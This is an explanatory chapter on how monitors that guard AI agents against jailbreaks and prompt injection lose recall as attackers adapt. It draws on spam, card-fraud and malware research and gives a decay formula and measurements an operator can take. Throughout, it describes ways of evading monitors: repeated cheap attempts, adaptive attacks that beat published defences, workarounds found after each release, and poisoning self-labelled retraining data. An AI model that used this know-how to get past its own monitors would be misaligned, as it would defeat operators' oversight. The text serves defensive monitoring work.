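Suppose a false refund claim is worth €46 and the monitor would flag it. If the cheapest disguise that gets past the monitor costs €10, the attacker still makes €36, but at €60 the attacker would lose money. A disguise can also ruin the attack itself, as when a spammer alters an advertisement until it no longer sells anything. An operator can defend an agent by making disguises more expensive or successful attacks less valuable, as well as by improving the monitor.

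Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. It missed 94 of the unaltered spam emails. The researchers then let a simulated spammer alter each email within a fixed budget, under three sets of rules. The filter missed 408 spam emails under the strictest rules and all 481 under the loosest.

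A second filter took the spammer's reasoning into account. For each incoming email, x′, it estimated the probability of seeing that text from a spammer by adding up the probabilities of all the original emails, x, that a rational spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam).

This filter missed between 93 and 164 spam emails, depending on the rules, and wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message.

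The improvement depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. If an email looks like undisguised spam and a disguise was feasible, the formula gives it zero probability of being spam, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. The second filter would therefore deliver spam from any attacker who did not adapt, so an operator using it would also have to keep the ordinary filter running.

Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could learn about a classifier. They found efficient ways to reverse-engineer linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the hand-scored refund profile does. Keeping a monitor's weights secret is therefore only a partial defence if attackers can keep trying and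 see the results.

### What another attempt costs

How long an attacker keeps trying depends on the price of a failure. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability s and brings in v, it is worth making as long as s × v is greater than c. The break-even success rate is c / v. With invented prices:

| Attempt | Cost | Gain | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a phone with a stolen card | €15 | €300 | 5% |
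| Telling a refund agent a false story from a new account | €0.05 | €46 | 0.1% |
| The same, if each claim needs a real order | €5 | €46 | 11% |

A thief whose purchase alerts the bank usually loses the card and has to buy another. An attacker whose story fails in a chat loses only a few minutes, or less if a program does the typing, and can tolerate hundreds of failures for each success. Attackers can therefore probably search for a weakness in an agent's monitor faster than card fraud would suggest. The operator has some control over this, as the last row shows. If the payment software accepts only one claim per delivered order, an attacker needs more than a new account to try again.

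In a public competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models, or nearly 600 attempts each (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). More attempts also help when the attacker is a program. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 tries, but only 66% at the largest budget. Both results concern the agents' models. An attacker who also faces a monitor has to get past the model and the monitor at once, and may lose their account before using up the budget.

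Published defences have done badly against attacks designed specifically for them. In October 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. When Abbasi and colleagues altered a single cue that attackers control, their tool-count detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, though they did not check whether the altered attacks would still work on an agent.

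Attackers in such tests usually learn the result of each attempt immediately. An operator can reveal less. For example, the agent can politely accept a suspicious refund claim while the payment software holds the money until the courier's record arrives. The attacker then waits days for the result and can't tell whether it came from the monitor, the record or an analyst, but honest customers have to wait too.

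### Training against predicted moves

Frankie Zeager, Aksheetha Sridhar and Nathan Fogal applied the adaptation game to real card payments in a student project at the University of Virginia. Their detector was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability of fraud. They worked out which strategy would get the most fraudulent payments past it, assumed fraudsters would use it next, and trained the classifier in advance to catch it.

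In *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018), Zeager's team found that classifiers trained against a fraudster's predicted moves and then retrained did better than static ones. The static classifiers had neither the predictions nor the retraining, so part of the gain may come from retraining alone. The team also calculated the fraudster's moves, whereas real thieves may settle for a strategy that is merely good enough, or know one that the researchers did not consider.

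A simulated attacker should be able to change only what a real one could. A thief chooses the amount and time of a payment, but a bank's fraud classifier also uses figures such as the card's total spending over the past day, which the thief can influence only by making payments. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated changes to the payment itself, recalculated the figures that depend on it, and trained the classifier on the results. On real card data, their method prevented performance losses of about 30% under attack and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack.

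The same distinction would matter for a refund agent. Customers control every word they write, but they can't change the courier's record or erase their earlier refunds. Testing the monitor against a simulated dishonest customer who can change only the words would show the operator how much the monitor depends on them. If the monitor's recall falls sharply, the operator should give more weight to the records.

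The loss of up to 7% also has to be worthwhile. A bank that faces constant fraud might accept it easily. An operator that rarely meets an adapting attacker would lose a little every day to protect against an attack that may not happen or may differ from the simulation.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how a language-model monitor performs over time. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

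About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to reconstruct how each jailbreak's popularity changed. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, weighting half of the draws towards those with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half towards those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest methods. They took the other 900 or so from forums and similar sites after checking them by hand. Most of the jailbreaks were reusable templates, to which the researchers added a different harmful request each time.

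The detector was a language model with about three billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-labeled data from the first month. Without further training, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts. Each version labelled that week's new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the next version learned from all the labels so far as if they were correct. Nobody checked any label after the first month. At the same false-positive rate, this retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt also missed 0.3%.

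For an operator, the fixed and retrained detectors would differ mainly in how many attacks they miss. If 1,000 of a million daily prompts were jailbreaks, the fixed detector would miss about 42 and the retrained one about three. Each would also raise nearly 1,000 false alerts a day, so only about half of its alerts would be real.

These results cover an easy kind of drift. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. The jailbreaks changed because new ones appeared and users' preferences shifted, perhaps partly in response to model updates, but nobody selected them to evade this detector. All the attacks also fitted in one message, and people had written them by hand.

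The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website were also variations on only 76 templates. Popular templates were reused repeatedly with different requests, so learning to recognize one helped the detector for months. There is no such repetition when a customer makes up a new story about a parcel or changes it halfway through the conversation. The 5.5% is therefore closer to the decay caused by changes in which templates are popular than to the decay caused by attackers adapting to evade detection.

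### When a monitor labels its own training data

Self-labelling works when each new attack is similar enough to previous ones for the current monitor to detect it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and old attacks score around 0.9. A variation that scores 0.7 gets the right label, and after retraining it scores 0.9 too. A further variation that would have scored 0.4 before retraining may now score 0.7. With repeated retraining, the monitor can keep detecting attacks that end up very different from the original ones, if they change in steps of this size.

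If attackers instead switch directly to a method that scores 0.1, the monitor labels every example harmless. Retraining on those labels trains it to treat the new method as safe, and the score may fall further. Recall measured against the labels doesn't reveal this, because the monitor produced them and so its recall is 100%.

Piet and colleagues tested such a jump with two families of automatically generated attacks that were not in their data. Among the attacks that drew a harmful reply, the retrained detector caught 10% of one family and 14% of the other. It had caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the original data.

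The method also needs a good start and frequent updates. With human labels for only the first week, results at a false-positive rate of 0.3% were much worse:

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Missed, own labels | Missed, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

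A detector that started with one week of labels and was never retrained missed 4.5%, so retraining it every two months on its own labels did not help. The researchers ran each variation only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

Two attempts to save computation also failed. After retraining on only the half of the data it was least sure about, the detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.0% without retraining. The detector's own labels are most likely to be wrong on uncertain cases, so including the easy cases may have kept those errors from dominating the training. When the researchers kept the language model fixed and retrained only a small classifier on top of it, self-labelling increased the share of missed jailbreaks from 3.6% to 4.4%. With human labels, the same design missed only 0.1%.

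In a thesis on bank fraud, Biarese classifies missed frauds that enter a detector's training data as poisoning, the security term for an attack that corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker can do this unintentionally, but an attacker who knows how the operator retrains the detector could also send sessions mainly to influence its next version. Piet and colleagues did not test this, and Dalvi and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the original training data.

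False alarms can become entrenched too. Piet and colleagues assumed that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, but it does change when the retailer opens a phone line for approving refunds. A monitor that labelled its own data would keep marking honest customers as attackers when they mention phone approval, and each round of retraining would make it more confident in those labels.

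An operator can limit the damage by setting aside attacks and harmless sessions that people have checked, and never training on them. If a new version does worse on these examples, the operator keeps the old one. Limiting how much of the training data can come from a single account or web page would also make deliberate poisoning harder. Neither measure detects kinds of attack that nobody has recognized yet.

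### Testing what a suspicious prompt does

Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which needs no training, to find unfamiliar jailbreaks. It runs only when the chatbot has given a harmful reply. A language model separates the user's harmful request from the surrounding text, which might be a reusable jailbreak. The detector then adds that text to each of ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, the text probably works as a general jailbreak. If the small model just repeats its answer to the original request, all the replies fall under one type and the detector raises no alert.

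This detector caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks in the two unfamiliar families, several times as many as the retrained detector did. It was less accurate on the original data, where it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Piet and colleagues suggest that it could flag new attack methods for analysts, who would add confirmed examples to the other detector's training data.

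The test works because a jailbreak is reusable and its effect is visible in the reply. An operator could try a similar test for text planted in a web page. They would give a sandboxed agent several unrelated tasks that involve reading the page and check whether it makes the same unrequested tool call each time. A false story about a parcel can't be tested this way, because the agent's reply is normal and the story would be just as persuasive from an honest customer.

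### How often to retrain, and what to forget

More frequent retraining helps only until the wait for labels becomes the main delay. Suppose reliable labels take seven days. With weekly retraining, the monitor first learns from a new attack seven to fourteen days after its first use. Daily retraining cuts that to seven to eight days, and hourly retraining would save less than another day. Attackers who switch methods every five days would stay ahead of all three schedules. Self-labelling avoids the wait, but it loses the independent evidence that would reveal a new method.

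When attacks change slowly, frequent retraining may be unnecessary. With a full month of human labels at the start, Piet and colleagues' detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks in the final month whether it retrained weekly or monthly. An operator could also retrain only when performance seems to be declining. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that detects possible declines and retrains itself without human help. On real data from blogs, this required far fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule. But without human labels, the group can detect a decline only from its classifiers' own behaviour, so it might miss an attack that all of them confidently accept.

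The operator also has to decide how long to keep examples. Old harmless sessions can mislead a monitor after the products or tools have changed. Partly for this reason, the card-fraud system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used only 15 days of investigators' verdicts and eight days of settled payments.

Training only on recent data is riskier when dealing with attacks, as Dalvi and colleagues found when they ran their game for many rounds. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. When the spammer used a certain disguise in one round, the next filter learned to associate it with spam, and the spammer then dropped it. Because each new filter learned only from the latest round, the following one had no examples of the old disguise and no longer associated it with spam, so the spammer could use it again.

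Keeping old attacks would break this cycle, and it would add little to the training set because attacks are rare. In the earlier example, analysts confirm 600 attacks among a million sessions a month, or 7,200 in a year. The operator could train on all 7,200 but only the past month's harmless sessions. Piet and colleagues kept everything, and warn that the training set would become expensive over several years. Most of the set's growth would come from harmless prompts.

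The operator should still review old attacks occasionally, because training on some of them would now teach the monitor to distrust honest customers. For example, any claim of phone approval was false before the phone line opened, but the same claim may now be true. If the training data combines old attacks with only new harmless sessions, the monitor may also learn to tell them apart by age, such as from a product name that no longer appears. The operator should remove such clues or keep some harmless sessions from each period.

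### Familiar attacks and new kinds

Computer security offers similar evidence of what updates can and cannot do. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested detectors on 184,103 Windows program files, with the malware split by the date it was first seen. A neural network that reads a program's raw bytes caught 99.92% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it missed little of the newer malware.

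Unfamiliar harmless software gave the network a great deal of trouble. When Canale left programs built with one common set of development tools out of the training data, the network gave 18% of them scores above 0.999. Any threshold high enough to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1% then missed all the malware. A classifier that used features of the files' structure still caught 99.2% of the malware. Nobody had altered the malware to defeat either detector. The network had apparently learned to recognize the development tools it knew, and a monitor that has trouble with new agent tools fails in the same way.

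Canale also simulated a large company's computer network with 26 types of attack, and built a detection system whose last step was a language model reviewing alerts. The system found 61% of attacks, with about six false alerts a day. In three new simulations with familiar types of attack, it found 57%. It found 17% of attacks whose types had not been used to tune it. Piet and colleagues saw a similar pattern, although their system and attacks were very different. Both detectors did well on new examples of familiar attacks but missed most attacks of a new kind.

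Further training can make the second problem worse. One small language model in Canale's study, which decided which alerts to dismiss, dismissed 36% of the alerts about real attacks of unfamiliar types. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, raised this to between 43% and 86% in six training runs. A second pass of ordinary training on labelled examples lowered it to 13%. A lower rate is not necessarily better overall, since a model that dismissed nothing would score 0% and leave analysts with every false alert.

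An operator can add a new monitor for each new attack instead of retraining a single one. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, a system of nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of malicious prompts. BAGEL averages the scores of a random selection of them. When a new attack appears, the operator trains one more 86-million-parameter classifier and leaves the others unchanged, so the update takes little compute and can't weaken the existing classifiers' detection of earlier attacks.

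However, averaging limits the effect of a newly added classifier. If BAGEL picks five classifiers at random from ten, the new one is used in only half of the decisions, and contributes a fifth of the average in those. Hassan and colleagues offer an optional program that selects the most suitable classifier for each prompt, but it needs retraining whenever a classifier is added.

The more varied training data did not solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks. On five collections of prompts that it had not trained on, BAGEL missed 34% of the malicious prompts and flagged 31% of the harmless ones. With the selection program, those rates were 32.5% and 28.8%. If one prompt in a thousand were malicious, the version without the selection program would raise more than 460 false alerts for every true one.

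### More attacks may mean more copies

An operator who prepares for new kinds of attack by generating thousands with an automated tool and training on the successful ones may end up with a weaker defence than a smaller collection would give. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report by Zorz (2026), describes an experiment with this result from the paper that introduced PIPETTE, a training system developed by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden.

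Researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small language model on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 successful injections, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

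A difference of eight tasks is weak evidence by itself, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of four setups. The rates of 47.5% and 27.5% do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose those 40 tasks after simple attacks had worked on them before any retraining. They attribute the pattern to a tool's tendency to repeat a successful trick in different words. Both tools try to enforce variety, but they measure it by wording, so thousands of attacks may represent only a few techniques.

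*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) had reported a similar failure in June. Adding attacks from RL-Hammer to a model's training data made the model better at resisting similar attacks but no better at resisting strategies it had not seen. The generated attacks clustered around two templates. *AutoPI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after the extra training.

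These experiments retrained the agent's own model. A monitor would learn from the same collections, so it could easily have the same problem, but the experiments do not measure how large it would be. The closest evidence for monitors is Tehabsim and colleagues' test on the language model Mistral, in which adding reference examples of one jailbreak family sharply reduced detection of the others.

Overall recall can hide this problem, because a monitor that misses every attack of a rare kind may still score 99%. *AutoPI* therefore also counts the categories of technique in which at least one attack succeeds. Three published defences removed between 7% and 19% of the distinct weaknesses it had found, but none reduced the number of categories with a successful attack. The defence that lowered the overall success rate most was not the one that removed the most weaknesses.

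PIPETTE gives its attack tool an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new technique. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Attackers with about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 difficult tasks. Since PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the agent's behaviour, this result does not show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

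An operator can apply the same idea to a monitor by sorting confirmed attacks by technique, training the monitor on all but one technique, and measuring its recall on the one left out. Repeating this for each technique would give a rough estimate of how well the monitor will detect the next new one. The estimate will probably be too high, because known techniques are likely to resemble one another more than they resemble whatever an attacker invents to get past this monitor.

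## Estimating how fast a monitor decays

A monitor's recall on techniques left out of its training shows how much recall it loses when attackers switch methods. The loss over a year also depends on how often they switch and how long the operator takes to respond. A simple model with invented, illustrative values can combine these quantities and show which matter most.

Suppose attackers replace their methods at a constant rate of λ per week. Then a share e^(−λt) of today's attacks use methods that existed t weeks ago. Half of all attacks use new methods after about 14 weeks if λ = 0.05, and after about ten days if λ = 0.5.

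The monitor catches a share r1 of attacks whose methods were in its training data, and a smaller share r0 of attacks with newer methods. Labelling, training and release take L weeks, so the newest training data is L weeks old on release day. The operator releases a new version every Δ weeks.

At t weeks after a release, the newest training data is L + t weeks old, so recall is

r0 + (r1 − r0) · e^(−λ(L + t)).

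To average this over the life of one version, integrate from t = 0 to t = Δ and divide by Δ:

average recall = r0 + (r1 − r0) · e^(−λL) · (1 − e^(−λΔ)) / (λΔ).

If methods rarely change, both factors after (r1 − r0) are close to 1 and recall stays near r1. If they change very fast, the factors are close to 0 and recall falls to near r0.

### A slow and a fast rate

This example uses r1 = 0.90, r0 = 0.30, L = 2 and Δ = 4. The two recall values resemble a result from Canale's simulated company network, where the best detection system found 97% of attacks of types that existed when Canale tuned its rules, but only 30% of attacks of types Canale wrote afterwards. A two-week delay is plausible if labels take as long as in card fraud, where Nguyen and colleagues found that banks block most compromised cards within a week to ten days.

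With a million sessions a day, 1,000 attacks and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the results are:

| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on release day | 84% | 52% |
| Recall just before the next release | 74% | 33% |
| Average recall | 79% | 40% |
| Attacks missed per day | 208 | 605 |
| Precision | 14% | 7% |

At the faster rate, the monitor misses almost three times as many attacks but raises only 7% fewer alerts, because most alerts are false in both cases. An operator who watches the number of alerts could easily overlook the difference.

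At the faster rate, cutting the delay L from two weeks to one raises average recall from 40% to 46%. Cutting only the retraining interval Δ, from four weeks to two, raises it to 44%. The gains are similar because each change reduces the average age of the newest training data, L + Δ/2, from four weeks to three. Making both changes raises recall to 53%.

Even if the operator retrained continuously, a two-week delay would limit recall to 52% at λ = 0.5. A monitor that detects more unfamiliar attacks would help more. If r0 were 0.70 instead of 0.30, average recall would be 73% with the original delay and schedule.

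### Rates fitted to jailbreaks and malware

Decay is easiest to measure on a monitor that nobody retrains. Its recall after t weeks is r0 + (r1 − r0) · e^(−λt), where r1 is its initial recall and r0 is the level its recall approaches over time. If r0 is known, two measurements are enough to calculate λ.

The fixed jailbreak detector tested by Piet and colleagues missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. If it never caught a new method, r0 is 0 and

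0.945 = 0.998 · e^(−39λ),

which gives λ = 0.0014 per week. At that rate, half of all jailbreaks would still use the original methods after more than nine years. This can't describe the jailbreaks themselves, since different templates dominated the daily samples at different times of the year. More probably, the detector caught most new templates because they resembled old ones. A rate of 0.05 fits the same two measurements if the detector caught 94% of attacks with new methods. The fall in recall alone can't distinguish slow change from fast but familiar change.

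The fitted rate predicts the effect of retraining fairly well. With weekly retraining and no label delay, the formula gives a miss rate of 0.27%, and the detector retrained on its own labels missed 0.3% of jailbreaks. For the fixed detector, the formula gives an average of 2.9% over the nine months, compared with a measured 4.2%, a difference within the measurement's margin of error of two percentage points.

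Malware provides a second fit. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) used 3.7 million Windows programs that the antivirus company Avast saw between July and December 2019. They trained each neural network on four weeks of programs and tested it on later weeks, with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless programs. In October, networks trained in September caught more than 95% of malware, but those trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75%. If recall starts at 95% and falls to 67.5% after about ten weeks, with r0 = 0, λ is 0.034 per week. The ranges of dates and results allow values from about 0.02 to 0.07.

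*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) followed two Android malware detectors for much longer. It trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. Drebin, a linear classifier, caught 49% of malware on average in the first two years and 39% over all four, which implies about 29% in the last two. If r0 is 0, a drop from 49% to 29% in 104 weeks gives λ = 0.005.

The last column of this table applies these rates to a monitor with L = 2 and Δ = 4, still assuming that it never catches a new method:

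| Data | λ per week | Share of initial recall kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues | 0.0014 | 99% |
| Android apps, Kan and colleagues | 0.005 | 98% |
| Windows programs, Bošanský and colleagues | 0.034 | 87% |

Another test by Canale measured the quantities separately. A classifier was trained on three months of Windows malware, then ran unchanged for eleven months. The share of each month's malware that came from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18%, so λ was about 0.004. Depending on the month, the classifier caught 70% to 96% of the malware from these new families and 97% to 99% of the malware from known ones. Most of the malware from new families was therefore similar enough to the training data to detect, and the same was probably true of the new jailbreak templates.

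Card-fraud data gives no clear decay rate. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained models on the earliest 60% of a public set of online payments and tested them on four later periods. A supervised classifier's AUROC did not fall significantly, so a fitted λ would be close to zero. However, AUROC can stay level while recall at a strict threshold falls. An anomaly detector's F1 score dropped from 0.27 to 0.20, but detectors trained on the later periods also scored lower on the last period than on the first. The drop therefore probably occurred because the later payments were harder to classify, not because the original detector had aged.

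### Attackers who target the monitor

None of these rates is a forecast for attackers who try to evade a particular monitor. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Bošanský and colleagues note that malware authors, who do try to evade antivirus software, can often test their files against the current version. But those malware authors were not reacting to the networks in this experiment, which existed only for research. Changing a program without breaking it also takes more work than rewording a false story about a parcel.

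*REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware detectors over three years and shows how different ordinary decay is from deliberate evasion. It measured both the detectors' ordinary performance and how often deliberate attacks evaded them. Regularly labelling selected new samples and retraining on them restored more ordinary performance than any other method, but attackers still succeeded 98% of the time on average when they knew the detector's internals and 89% when they didn't. Training on simulated evasions reduced attackers' success to nearly zero but did little to stop ordinary decay. Combining the two methods improved ordinary performance, and attackers succeeded about 20% of the time.

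Bošanský and colleagues found that training on simulated evasions made their networks harder to fool with similar evasions, but barely better at detecting the next week's real malware, which again shows that these are two separate abilities. An operator who measures a low λ on past attacks has therefore learned little about how well the monitor will withstand an attacker who tests messages against it.

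### A way round every release

Attackers who experiment may get past a monitor suddenly. Suppose they find a reliable workaround one week after each release and share it, so that recall drops from 90% to 30% and stays there until a new version blocks it. With a release every four weeks, average recall is

(1 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.30) / 4 = 0.45.

In the million-session example, the monitor misses 100 attacks a day in the first week and 700 a day in the other three weeks. Gradual decay at λ = 0.37 would give the same monthly average, but recall would start at 59% and end at 37%. Only weekly measurements would distinguish the two.

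If L is still two weeks, retraining every two weeks leaves average recall at 45% rather than raising it to 60%. Attackers find the workaround in week 1, but the version released in week 2 has no training data from after week 0, so the workaround still succeeds. The version released in week 4 is the first trained on examples of it. Attackers find the next workaround a week later, and the cycle repeats.

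Cutting the delay to half a week wouldn't help by itself either, because the next release would still be in week 4. But if the operator did both, the week-2 version would include examples of the workaround and average recall would reach 60%. In the gradual model each improvement helps by itself, whereas here the operator may need both to see any benefit.

The average would also rise to 60% if the operator kept the original schedule but attackers took two weeks to find each workaround. The operator could try to slow them down by giving them less feedback, for example by delaying suspicious refunds without saying why.

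### Where the assumptions fail

Real decay is uneven. In one week at the end of November, even the oldest networks in the Avast data caught more than 80% of malware, after their low results in October. A formula in which recall can only fall cannot represent this recovery. Fitting λ to that week would give about 0.01 or less, under a third of the October estimate. Drebin's F1 score also fell to 0.31 early in the third year of testing, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and then dropped to 0.14 in the final quarter.

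Sometimes the dataset causes a sudden decline. Kan and colleagues also tested a classifier on EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs, and the classifier's recall dropped sharply in January 2018. EMBER's creators had deliberately included harder-to-detect malware from that year. On malicious PDF files, by contrast, performance was stable for ten weeks.

If the rate varies, putting its average into the formula gives the wrong recall. Suppose λ is 0.05 for half the year and 0.5 for the other half. With the earlier values, and ignoring the changeover between the two halves, recall averages 59% over the year. Using the average rate, 0.275, would give 51%. An operator who saw only these two figures would not know that recall is only 40% when λ is 0.5.

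The value of r0 varies even more, because "new" can mean a slight variation or an unfamiliar kind of attack. Piet and colleagues' retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of successful attacks in two unfamiliar families. By contrast, *PP3D* (2025) describes a browser-based detector of manipulative web pages, such as scams. It caught 97.8% of attacks collected well after its training data, with a 1% false-positive rate. If that is r0, attackers could replace their methods every week without reducing recall much. However, the test used only 500 harmless images, so the false-positive rate is based on five false alerts. The attackers were also not trying to evade this detector. Attackers who do try will keep whatever works, so r0 can approach zero even if the monitor catches most of the new methods people try.

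The false-positive rate can also change. In Canale's test on Windows malware, the AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless programs flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. If the false-positive rate in the million-session example rose by the same factor of 6.2, the monitor would raise about 31,000 false alerts a day instead of 4,995. At λ = 0.05, precision would fall from 14% to 2.5%, although average recall would still be 79%. Raising the threshold to reduce false alerts would lower r1 and r0, even if attackers had changed nothing.

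### What an operator can measure

An operator knows Δ from its release schedule. It can measure L by comparing each release date with the date of the newest reliably labelled sessions in the training data. The other quantities require tests:

| Quantity | Measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | New test attacks that use known methods | Testers' attacks may differ from real ones |
| r0 | Test attacks that use methods kept out of training | Real attackers may find better methods |
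| λ | Share of attacks in random audits that use methods absent from the training data | Audits find few attacks |

Confirmed alerts contain many more attacks than random audits do, but estimating λ from them gives too low a value because the monitor catches known methods more often. Suppose 40% of attacks use methods that have appeared since the newest training data, which is four weeks old. With r1 = 0.90 and r0 = 0.30, only 18% of the confirmed attacks will use new methods. Calculating λ from the confirmed attacks gives 0.05 instead of the correct 0.13. If the operator has measured r1 and r0, it can correct the estimate by dividing the number of confirmed attacks in each group by the recall for that group.

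Random audits avoid this bias but may be too slow. Reviewing 5,000 random unflagged sessions a week for four weeks would uncover about four missed attacks if recall is 79% and about twelve if it is 40%. That is usually enough to distinguish the two recall rates, but the operator has released a new version by then.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) suggests another way to notice new methods. It tests whether a stream of prompts contains jailbreaks from a new source, rather than only judging prompts one at a time, and does not require knowing whether any jailbreak succeeded. A positive result could prompt an audit, but attacks that resemble ordinary customers' messages may not change the stream enough to be detected.

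Planted test attacks measure decay faster because their labels are known from the start. Testers could run 200 attacks a week against a copy of the agent and monitor. If recall were 79%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, small enough to detect a drop to 40% within a week. Using a copy prevents the agent from issuing real refunds and keeps the attacks out of the training data.

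The planted attacks also have to be varied. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published jailbreak family all made the same request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. They built a replacement set with 850 distinct requests. For a refund agent, two hundred versions of one missing-parcel story would test little more than that story. Testers also have to update the set, because an unchanged monitor will have the same recall on a fixed set of attacks even if real attacks have changed.

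Operators cannot measure λ with planted attacks, because testers decide how many of those attacks use new methods. Suppose an audit shows that 30% of real attacks use new methods, and the monitor catches 90% of planted attacks that use known methods and 30% of those that use new ones. Its overall recall is then about 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 72%.

### Replaying past data in order

An operator with a year of labelled sessions can also estimate the decay from past data, for example by training a monitor on the first three months and testing it separately on each later week. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), which Kan and colleagues later extended, gives three rules for such tests. All training data must be older than all test data. Harmless and malicious examples must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to tell periods apart. The test data must contain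 a realistic share of attacks.

Breaking these rules can make a detector look far better than it is. When Pendlebury and colleagues mixed apps from all three years of their data in both training and testing, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91. When they trained it on the first year and tested it on the next two, it scored 0.58. A second detector scored 0.32 in a realistic test, where malware made up 10% of the training and test data, but 0.96 when malware made up 90% of both.

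To summarize performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the Area Under Time (AUT). If f₁, f₂, …, f_N are the results in N successive periods, the AUT is

[(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_(N−1) + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

The area under time (AUT) for recalls of 90%, 80% and 60% in three successive months is (85% + 70%)/2 = 77.5%, the mean of the averages for each pair of adjacent months. The AUT makes detectors easy to compare but doesn't show when they fail. Over four years, Drebin and a neural network that used the same features had nearly equal AUTs for the F1 score, 0.50 and 0.49. The neural network was better for most of the second year and worse early in the third. For an operator that retrains monthly, performance in the first few weeks matters more than the four-year average.

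Each period must also contain enough examples. Pendlebury and colleagues used one-month periods so that each would have at least 1,000 apps, about 100 of them malicious. The accuracy of a recall estimate depends mostly on the number of attacks. An operator with 150 confirmed attacks a week could measure a recall of 80% to within about six or seven percentage points.

Some weeks are harder than others, so the operator should compare old and new monitors on the same week. Bošanský and colleagues added a reference model that had also trained on other examples from the test period. The gap in recall between this model and a regularly retrained one measures how much recall is lost for lack of current data. On EMBER, with monthly periods, the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to more than 12. It was much smaller on the Avast data with weekly periods, though the datasets also differed in other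 ways.

A replay can also show how many labels retraining needs. Without retraining, Drebin's AUT for the F1 score was 0.58 over two years. Labelling every new app and retraining each month raised it to 0.82 but required 71,988 labels. Labelling only the 5% of apps that Drebin classified with the least confidence raised it to 0.78, about 85% of the possible improvement, with 3,589 labels. Choosing uncertain cases worked much less well in card fraud, where attacks are far rarer than in this dataset, in which 10% of apps were malicious.

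Attackers developed the replayed attacks against the monitors running at the time, so replaying them does not show how attackers would respond to a new one. To estimate how long a new version will last, an operator can have testers attack it with the same feedback that customers get, and record how many days they take to find a method that works repeatedly. If they need about a week, the calculation with sudden drops is a better guide than a rate fitted to past data.
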